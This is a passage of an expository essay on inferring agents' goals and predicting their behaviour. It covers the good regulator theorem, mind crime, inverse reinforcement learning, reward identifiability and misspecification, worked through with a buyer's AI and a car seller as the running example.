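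By this standard, a list with the entries "cold: heater on" and "warm: heater off" is a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that copied its input to its output would qualify too. He also notes that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it never has to work anything out. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which would count as good. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they regard these as needlessly complicated.

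Later authors have tried to repair the idea. Wentworth finds conditions under which a regulator must store information about the system. The regulator receives some information now and more later, and the later information determines which of many tasks it has to perform. If it must perform every task optimally while remembering as little as possible, its memory has to be equivalent to the correct probabilities for the system's state, given the earlier information. A buyer's AI in this position would need to remember how likely each of the seller's possible reservation prices is, but it wouldn't need to remember or reproduce how the seller arrived at one.

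*General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that any AI agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning an internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes. An AI that bargained well with all kinds of people would presumably have to know a lot about how people respond to offers, but knowing this is different from repeating the process inside them that produces the responses.

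*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem by changing what "model" means. Whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, updated as new information comes in. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. The beliefs can be trivial, however. A heater that is always on, in a room where that happens to keep the temperature comfortable, has one internal state, so the only belief an observer can attribute to it is that the room is in a condition where staying on will work.

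The theorems support the claim that good prediction or control often requires information about the target, but not the stronger claim that it requires a simulation. The rule x → 5x + 3 (mod 16) is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because 25 calculations give the millionth value exactly without retracing the program's steps. The stronger claim is more plausible for a target like the chain of hashes, if the answer must be exact.

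### Mind crime

More detailed predictions may still require something closer to simulation. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares models of a person with models of an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but one good enough for engineers has to calculate how air flows over the wings. As the predictions get more detailed, the calculation may come to resemble a simulated flight. If the best model of a person's behaviour similarly reproduced much of their thinking, the model might be conscious while it ran.

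The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds of this kind "mind crime". An AI could commit it without doing anything to the outside world. For example, to predict how a seller would react to 50 possible offers, it might run a detailed copy of the seller 200 times for each offer to allow for chance. Many of these 10,000 runs might be of a worried person being pressed to sell, and the AI would delete each copy once it had answered. If the copies are conscious, this could be a serious wrong even if the real seller gets a good price.

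It is uncertain whether detailed simulations of people would be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that containing a model is not enough for consciousness, since a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the good regulator theorem's sense and nobody thinks it is conscious. This is a good reply to the claim that every model is a mind, but Arbital is concerned with models that reproduce a person's thinking in detail. *From Maps to Metabolism* also draws on theories that tie genuine agency to the metabolism of living things. If consciousness depends on metabolism too, even a perfect computer simulation of a person would lack it.

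An AI's designers have no agreed test for how much detail is safe, so they have a moral reason to prefer the least detailed method that predicts well enough. For example, when a seller's minimum price and deadline are enough to predict the sale, running a copy of the seller would add a moral risk and gain the buyer almost nothing.

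## Inferring goals from actions

To predict a sale from the seller's minimum price and deadline, the buyer first has to infer both from the seller's actions. This is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program starts with a reward function and learns which actions earn the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its usual form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), although economists had studied similar questions in the 1970s.

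### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer each other's goals by assuming that others act more or less rationally, and then reasoning in reverse. An observer can do this as follows:

1. List the goals the agent might have, and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out how good each available action would be.
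3. Convert these values into the probability that an agent with that goal would do what the observer has just seen.
4. Raise the probability of the goals that made the action likely, and lower the others.

For the third step, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent is noisily rational, so it chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

P(action a | goal g) = exp(β × Q_g(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_g(a′)).

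Here Q_g(a) is the value of action a to an agent with goal g, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. The fourth step is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

where P(goal) is the prior and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

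Imagine a walker in a long corridor with exit A at one end and exit B at the other. The observer has no idea which exit the walker wants, so each has a prior of 0.5. The value of a move is minus the number of steps that will remain after it. For someone who wants A, a step towards A leaves the exit two steps nearer than a step away would. At β = 1, such a walker steps towards A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88,

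and a walker who wants B takes the same step by mistake with probability 0.12. One step towards A therefore raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

At β = 0.25, the same two steps raise the probability of A to only 0.62 and then 0.73. Each step towards A multiplies the odds on A by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and 1.6 when β is 0.25. The observer therefore learns as much from eight steps by the erratic walker as from two by the reliable one.

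The prior matters too, but a reliable walker's steps soon outweigh it. If nine people in ten leave by B, one step towards A at β = 1 raises the probability that the walker is heading for A to 0.45, and a second step raises it to 0.86.

To predict the next move, the observer averages over the possible goals:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions).

With even priors and β = 1, the probability that the walker's third step is also towards A is 0.87. This is lower than the 0.98 probability that A is the goal, because a walker who wants A still steps the wrong way 12% of the time. At β = 0.25, the probability of a third step towards A is only 0.56, slightly better than a coin toss.

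### What people infer from a path

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed volunteers animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a model in which the alien occasionally changes its goal, compared with 0.82 for a model in which the goal is fixed.

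A much cruder rule did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.96. It ignores the path so far and favours whichever goal the dot has just moved towards. Its errors came mainly in mazes where the wall had a gap. A dot that walked around the wall had not taken the short route to B through the gap. When its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The better model also gave A the higher rating, but the crude rule rated the two about the same.

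In another experiment, people watched an alien's earlier trips and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien had made a detour through the same place on every earlier trip, people expected another detour. A model that allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal correlated with their judgements at 0.96. The model with a single goal always predicted the most direct route, and its correlation was −0.03.

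An observer's list of possible goals can therefore matter as much as the formula. If the real goal isn't on the list, the observer has to treat the behaviour as noise. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted best with β at 2. A change of goal could explain changes of direction that had to count as mistakes under a fixed goal.

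These correlations measure agreement with people's guesses about imaginary aliens, so they don't measure how often such guesses are right about real people. They also don't settle the dispute between theory and simulation because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an observer could get the values from a theory of rational action or from their own ability to plan.

### Adding beliefs

So far the observer has assumed that the walker knows which exits are open. Suppose exit A is locked today and there is a notice about it in the lobby. Someone who walks towards A anyway looks irrational to an observer who assumes everyone knows about the lock. The behaviour makes sense once the observer considers combinations of goals and beliefs, such as "wants A and thinks it is open".

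This makes other actions more ambiguous. A walker heading for B may want B, or may want A and think it is locked. Watching more steps towards B won't distinguish the two, but knowing whether the walker has passed the notice helps. Baker and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to see. They didn't build it for these experiments, partly because optimal planning under uncertainty takes too much computation. An observer would have to approximate it.

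### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

"Reach exit A" is a very simple reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning often allows a separate number for every action in every state, and then many reward functions fit the same behaviour. This happens even when the observer knows exactly how rational the agent is. (Unknown biases make it worse.)

Ng and Russell began with a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on its state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their test for whether a reward function fits. In every state s, the action a* that the agent takes must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action a would:

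Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any behaviour at all, because both sides are zero. Multiplying a reward function that passes by ten produces another that passes. Ng and Russell choose the one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives most clearly. That gives a definite answer, but it adds no evidence about what the agent wants.

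Mistakes make the problem easier. If the agent is noisily rational, the formula for its choices implies that

ln [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to action a in state s. The walker who goes the right way 88% of the time and the wrong way 12% of the time has revealed that the right way is worth about 2 units more, provided the observer knows that β is 1. This removes the ambiguity about scale. But the value of an action includes everything that follows from it, and the observer can't tell how much of it comes at once and how much later. A seller who turns down $8,500 may want to drive the car for another week or may expect a better offer next week.

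The random-looking part of the behaviour is also ambiguous. In economists' models, the agent makes no mistakes but has passing reasons that the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the model predicts exactly the same choices as the usual noisily rational model, in which the agent does make mistakes. In that case, a buyer couldn't tell from a seller's choices alone whether the seller was careless or had hidden reasons.

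The ambiguity about timing has an exact form, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is what the agent multiplies a reward by for each step of delay. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Every action available in a state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the agent's choices don't change.

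Suppose the corridor runs through a lobby. One walker doesn't care about the lobby, while another gains 3 points on entering it and loses 3 on leaving. Without discounting, the gains and losses cancel by the time the second walker leaves the building, so the two behave identically.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this is the only ambiguity left for a noisily rational agent when the observer knows its policy, β, γ and the effects of its actions. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward function

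R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

will produce the policy π. Every reward function that produces π has this form. In a corridor of ten squares, with a choice of left or right in each, there are 20 rewards to find. The policy supplies ten independent numbers, since the two probabilities in each square add up to 1, so ten remain free.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows how to combine prior knowledge with an agent's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. But if two reward functions produce the same policy, every observation is equally likely under both, so more data of the same kind can't change the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value.

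### Watching the agent in several environments

Changing the environment can help an observer distinguish between rewards that explain an agent's actions equally well in the original environment. Suppose a coffee machine stands next to an exit at one end of a corridor, and a walker always heads that way. The observer can't tell whether the walker wants coffee or wants to leave. If someone moves the machine to the other end, the walker's next trip will probably show which.

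The lobby example shows when this works for potential shaping. If the second walker's 3 points come from arriving in the lobby, the two walkers will behave the same way in any building, and the observer can predict both equally well. But the points might come from stepping towards the lobby, whether or not the walker gets in. In that case, if the lobby door is locked, the second walker will keep pushing at it for the points, while the first gives up and goes elsewhere.

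Cao and colleagues study rewards of this second kind, which depend on the state and the action. They prove that an observer can determine the reward, up to an added constant, from the agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, if the agent wants the same things in both. Behaviour under two different discount rates can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows most clearly when this fails. The observer can't determine the reward if some shaping in one environment gives exactly the same rewards as some shaping in the other. When the environments are only slightly different, the observer can determine the reward in principle, but small errors in estimating the agent's behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

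Observing an agent in two environments still gives no information about situations it never gets into. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions. It finds the same ambiguity in a single environment, and also finds that the reward could have any value wherever the agent has no chance of going.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment, because less of the future remains to influence the agent's choices as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before the deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the agent's actions can take it through a wide enough variety of states. However, the observer needs to know the probability of every action at every stage, which means watching many similar approaches to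 a deadline, and someone buying a used car sees only one.

### Keeping a set of possible rewards

Since one answer is often impossible, some recent work keeps every reward function that fits and looks for evidence that removes some of them. Researchers call what remains the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this to several imperfect people or programs that share one true reward function. For each demonstrator, the observer needs an upper limit ε on how far their results fall short of the best possible. A reward function r stays in the set only if, for every demonstrator,

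(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator's total under r) ≤ ε.

For example, suppose an office has three exits whose values to the staff add up to 1. Ann always uses exit A, which is within 0.1 of the best exit in value. Values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C fit this. Then the observer learns that Bob, who wants the same things, always uses B, which is within 0.2 of the best. This rules out 0.9, 0.1 and 0, because B would be 0.8 worse than A. Values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 still fit. C could also be the best exit, but its value can't be more than about 0.43.

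Each demonstrator adds a condition that reward functions must meet, so the set of candidates can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the new demonstrator does enough things that nobody had done before and the limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour is small enough. Under further conditions, demonstrations from a varied group can rule out every reward function that scores the truly best behaviour far below the highest possible score, even if no member of the group behaves nearly that well.

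A set that leaves out the wrong rewards may still contain useless ones. A reward that values all three exits equally makes every choice equally good, so it always fits and predicts nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore need extra rules for choosing a reward from the set. Somebody also has to set the limits. If Bob's choice were 0.3 short of the best under his true reward, a limit of 0.2 would exclude that reward.

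### The cost of inferring goals

In the corridor, the observer can find the value of each move by counting squares. In most problems, the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem once for every candidate goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why this takes so much computation. A standard method repeatedly updates the value of every state, and each round takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With five actions and 100,000 states, that is about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per round for a single goal. Each round takes far fewer operations if each action can lead to only a few states, as in a maze.

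The number of states also grows quickly. If eight quantities describe a car sale and each can take ten values, there are 10⁸ states, and a ninth quantity makes it 10⁹. Inferring beliefs as well as goals also multiplies the number of candidates. If someone is walking to one of ten exits in a building and may think each exit is open or locked, there are 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 possible combinations of goal and belief.

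Most agents can't plan this thoroughly either, and an observer can exploit that. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that an agent does a limited amount of searching for a plan, carries out the part it has found, and then plans again. Their program starts with several imagined agents for each possible goal, each with a partial plan. As the real agent moves, the program gives more weight to the imagined agents whose plans match those moves. It extends a plan only when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens, so it never needs a complete solution for any goal.

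They compared it with the usual Bayesian method in a puzzle with about 100,000 states, where an agent collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of three gems. On average, their program took 0.86 seconds per observed step and examined 2,099 states, while the usual method took 154 seconds and examined 250,000. Three quarters of the way through each path, their program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The usual method was still at chance, 33%, because its calculations hadn't converged. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the usual method was faster and ended up more accurate, at 92% against 67%.

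Treating agents as limited planners also helps to explain their failures. In the key puzzle, an agent may use up its only key and then find it needs another to reach the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program can infer that the agent wanted the gem but didn't think far enough ahead, whereas an observer who expects perfect plans would conclude that it never wanted that gem. In a small pilot study, the program's guesses about such paths correlated with people's guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the usual method.

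Most of the imperfect paths in the accuracy tests came from the same kind of planner that the program assumed, which probably made its task easier. On paths made by five human volunteers, the program was right 79% of the time in the key puzzle and 73% in a word puzzle with five possible goals. It also chose from a short list of goals written by the researchers, which it would not have for a real seller.

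The method runs something like the agent's planning, with ten imagined agents per goal in these tests. But it uses the same general planner for every agent, with a few settings for how long and how carelessly the agent searches, so it is far less than a copy of the particular agent.

An observer can also do less work per person by inferring preferences for many similar people together. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%.

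### Agents who are inferring each other's goals

Inferring an agent's goals is harder when the agent is responding to others whose goals it doesn't know. Someone who stands still may be lazy, or may be waiting for a colleague to help. To tell which, an observer needs to know what that person expects the colleague to do.

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, tested a way to infer agents' goals from their actions in a simulated rescue. A medic and an explorer search a grid for victims, and both have to be in the same place to evacuate anyone. The observer first lists a few possible reward functions for each agent, such as one that values only its own tasks and one that values only helping. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out what each agent could have concluded about the other at every step. Finally, it infers each agent's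 reward separately, assuming that the agent expected its partner to act in line with those conclusions.

The results depended heavily on the observer's starting list of possible rewards. When the list contained the true rewards, their opposites and the option of no goals, the observer identified the true ones. When the observer instead assumed that each agent believed its partner had opposite goals, the inferred rewards never settled. The method also produced behaviour similar to the original when the agents began without knowing each other's goals and learned them as they interacted. All of these agents were programs, and Wu and colleagues hadn't yet tried the method on people.

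Even with the true rewards on the list, the final estimates of the medic's motives were poor. The medic's real reward weighted evacuating victims at 0.63 and waiting at 0.03, but the method inferred 0.26 and 0.23. The medic often has to wait for the explorer before evacuating anyone, so an agent rewarded for waiting itself can look much like one that waits in order to evacuate victims.

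## When the agent's rationality is also unknown

To infer what a walker wants, an observer must assume something about how the walker's wants affect its steps. If the rationality parameter β is 1, a single step towards exit A raises the probability that the walker wants A from 0.5 to 0.88. If β is −1, the walker chooses worse actions more often than better ones, and the same step raises the probability that it wants B to 0.88.

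A negative β can describe someone who has misread the signs, thinks each exit is where the other one is, and so usually walks away from the exit they want. A clear-headed walker who wants A moves just like a confused one who wants B, so an observer who considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely learns nothing about the goal, however many steps the walker takes. But after two steps towards A, this observer expects a third with probability 0.87, as would an observer who knew that β was 1.

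### Any motive can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They imagine an observer who knows the agent's whole policy π and how its environment works. The observer looks for a planner p and a reward function R that fit the policy, meaning p(R) = π.

Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. It also hardly limits the planner, since any planner that outputs π for some reward function remains a candidate.

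Suppose a seller receives only two offers, $7,000 and $9,000, and refuses the first and accepts the second. The table gives four explanations for this behavior, with the reward for each possible action. In the first row, the rewards are in thousands of dollars.

| What the seller wants | Refuse $7,000 | Accept $7,000 | Refuse $9,000 | Accept $9,000 | How the seller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
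| Money, with a floor of $8,000 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| To do what it does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| To do the opposite | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward |

Most people would give the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call explanations like the other three degenerate, but all four produce the same policy. Watching the seller in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping, but it can't remove the ambiguity between these explanations, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever the seller does in any environment.

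The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to help. Suppose a robot must open one of two doors for a walker, and each door is worth between −1 and 1 to the walker. Opening the wrong door can leave the walker up to 2 points worse off. If the robot can't rule out any reward function, the best it can do is toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this result. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

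### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The degenerate explanations are very simple by this measure.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other. This takes a short extra instruction of some fixed length c, so

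K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Anyone who has the policy can also build a degenerate explanation from it with another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this", of length d:

K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(π) + d ≤ K(p, R) + c + d.

Therefore, no explanation that fits the agent's behavior can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, since reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs.

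Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To explain what these people wanted, we would have to separate the bias from the real preference in every price, and the policy contains only the prices. If this took 100 extra bits, the explanation people would accept would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely than a degenerate one, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every bit.

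This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call their main statements about simplicity "semi-formal", and the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0, which would make it the simplest. The argument depends on using a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help the sensible explanation, because following a fixed rule takes no longer than the policy itself. In a note introducing Armstrong's forum post on the theorem, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine learning systems favour simple answers, though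 he expects these to fail too.

### Prediction without the motive

The theorem doesn't limit prediction, because it assumes the observer already knows the policy. A buyer who believes any row of the table will correctly expect the seller to refuse $7,000 and accept $9,000.

An observer can make this kind of prediction with a wrong planner and a wrong reward function, as long as the two errors cancel. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program learning to imitate a person doesn't have to infer the person's real preferences if the ones it infers help it imitate that person well.

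An observer's predictions can fail when it keeps its account of an agent's motive but changes its account of the agent's rationality. Suppose a walker wants to reach B but keeps heading for A because the signs are wrong, and the observer concludes that the walker wants A. The observer's predictions will be good until somebody corrects the signs. The observer will then be even more confident that the walker will keep heading for A, but the walker will turn round.

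### Shared assumptions about mistakes

People judge each other's motives and mistakes, and they often agree. For example, anyone would say that the boy at Stich's lemonade stand is bad at sums. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

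Even a weak assumption of this kind is useful. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a reader describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich with it. The reader says it would be absurd to explain this as wanting to be stabbed but being perfectly bad at getting what they wanted. Armstrong replies that any particular absurd explanation is easy to reject, but a huge number of others would remain. Both are right, because assuming that people usually do what helps them get what they want rules out the fourth row of the table but leaves many ordinary cases unclear.

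*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who instead assumes that the student gives too much weight to immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. Both assumptions treat the student as roughly rational, with a bias that many people have.

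People's shared assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

By reading what people write about each other, a very capable AI could presumably learn how they make these judgements. It could then predict what most people would say about a seller's motives. The theorem doesn't affect this prediction, because what people say is behaviour. To judge whether most people would be right about the seller, the AI would need assumptions of its own.

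### Learning an agent's biases

An observer who already knows what someone wants in one task can infer that person's biases from their actions, then allow for those biases in other tasks. Rawat and Rust give the example of a tennis server, whose reward can be taken as 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the observer can infer something about the server's beliefs from the server's choices.

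Shah and colleagues tested this approach on simulated agents in small grid worlds, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each kind also had a noisy version. For each kind of agent, a neural network used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how the agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new examples. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by working out the best plan for them and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward that plan earned.

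On average, the network earned 90% after learning the agents' biases. The same kind of network earned 80% when it modeled every agent as noisily rational, and 67% when it modeled them all as perfectly rational. A version given no known rewards still earned about 86%, but only because it started with a near-perfect planner and then adjusted it. Without that starting point, it scored about zero. The theorem would lead one to expect this, since nothing in the data prevented the network from settling on a degenerate explanation.

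Learning the planner also had a drawback when the agents were perfectly rational. An exact planning method that correctly assumed rationality earned 98%, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. But for noisily rational agents, where that assumption was wrong, the exact method earned only 9%, while the network earned 91%.

In the same experiment, Shah and colleagues moved the walls and had each method predict the agents' next moves. For perfectly rational agents, the best predictor was a network without the near-perfect starting point. It predicted 72% of their moves, although its inferred rewards had earned only 3%. The exact method, whose inferred rewards had earned 98%, predicted 26%. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. The network's planner and reward function predicted well together, even though the reward function was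 almost useless as a guide to what the agents wanted.

These agents were all programs that planned the same way in every grid. People probably don't plan so consistently, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because they have different habits for different tasks. A tennis player's mistakes on court may reveal little about how the same person sells a car.

Other researchers assume a particular kind of imperfect planner and estimate its details. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats irrational behaviour as the result of poor memory, though its memory model is probably too simple for real people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that agents act on incomplete information because gathering it takes effort. Even with this assumption, observing an agent in several environments only narrows its possible rewards to a set of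 candidates.

A bias that the observer understands can be more informative than perfect rationality. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away whichever reward is larger, so its actions reveal nothing about which it prefers. An overly optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals its preference.

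### Looking inside the agent

An observer who can examine how an agent works has evidence that the policy alone doesn't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one possible pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. Her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose.

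If Alice is a program, her code could show which of two versions she is. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance. A programmer could have chosen a misleading label, and a human brain has no such labels.

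Some agents may have nothing inside them that corresponds to a want. Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, after which it presses another. Its complete program fits three descriptions: it always wants to press the first button and the switch interferes, it always wants to press the second and the switch lets it do so, or the switch changes what it wants.

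Internal evidence is more clearly useful for prediction. The two versions of Alice both call in this hand, but they would react differently if Bob began to look nervous. Someone who has read the code knows this without waiting for Bob to look nervous.

### How much small errors matter

An observer with a roughly correct model of the agent's planner may still infer the wrong reward function, depending on which detail is wrong. Errors about β are fairly harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that if an agent is noisily rational, an observer who knows its policy can assume any positive β and still infer a reward function that ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one.

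For example, suppose the true β is 0.25 and one action is worth 2 points more than another. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so an observer who assumes that β is 1 infers a difference of 0.5 points. Every difference shrinks by the same factor of four, so the ranking of the actions stays the same and would reverse only if β were negative.

Errors about the discount factor γ are more serious. Suppose someone can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or go through a café, which gives 1 point on entry and nothing afterwards. This person's γ is 0.98, but an observer thinks it is 0.99. The observer could explain the same behaviour with a reward of −989 for entering the café and 1,000 for leaving it, because

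−989 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1.

With the person's real discount factor, these rewards would make the café worse than going straight home:

−989 + 0.98 × 1,000 = −9.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an observer that is even slightly wrong about γ, or about the effects of the agent's actions, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. Two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies identically and 1 apart if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

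There may be no correct γ for people. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The first choice requires γ to be above 100/110, or about 0.909 per day, and the second requires it to be below that.

These are worst-case results, however, because a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if one of them is as unlikely as hating to enter a café and loving to leave it. An observer whose prior rules out such rewards may do much better, as long as it doesn't also rule out the true reward. Skalse and Abate note that *Human irrationality* found large errors in practice when the assumed planner was wrong, but smaller errors when it was closer to the true planner.

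An observer who only wants to predict the walker in the same surroundings can keep the strange café rewards and the wrong γ, because together they give exactly the right probability that the walker will go in.

### The "easy" goal inference problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed what he calls the easy goal inference problem, which removes every practical obstacle to inferring what someone wants. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any possible series of observations, and must find a reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. Christiano argues that this problem remains unsolved except in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their mistakes is good enough.

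People usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts perfectly. An AI that copied the table would act exactly as the person does, mistakes included. To do better on the person's behalf, it would have to know which actions were mistakes, and Christiano doubts that describing people's mistakes is any easier than describing all of their behaviour. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour without solving this problem.

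A buyer's AI that had such a table for the seller could look up the reply to any offer without knowing why the seller would give it. In a real negotiation, however, the AI has seen only a few entries. To fill in the rest, it needs some account of what stays the same about the seller when the situation changes. Explanations that fit the known entries equally well may lead to different predictions for the others.

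## Predicting behaviour in situations not yet observed

A car dealer has cut prices every Sunday for a year. A buyer who has noticed this can save money by waiting for Sunday, without knowing why the dealer does it. The reason matters once circumstances change. Suppose a street festival will fill the showroom next Sunday. A dealer who thinks Sunday shoppers have less money will cut prices as usual, but one who thinks cuts are profitable only when the showroom is empty won't. Every Sunday so far has been quiet, so the year's records fit both beliefs equally well.

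The dealer wants money and pursues it sensibly in both cases, so knowing the dealer's motive and rationality wouldn't be enough to predict what the dealer will do. The buyer also has to know the dealer's world model, which includes what the dealer thinks would happen in circumstances that have never come up. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can learn about an agent's world model from past behaviour alone.

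### What the observer knows at the start

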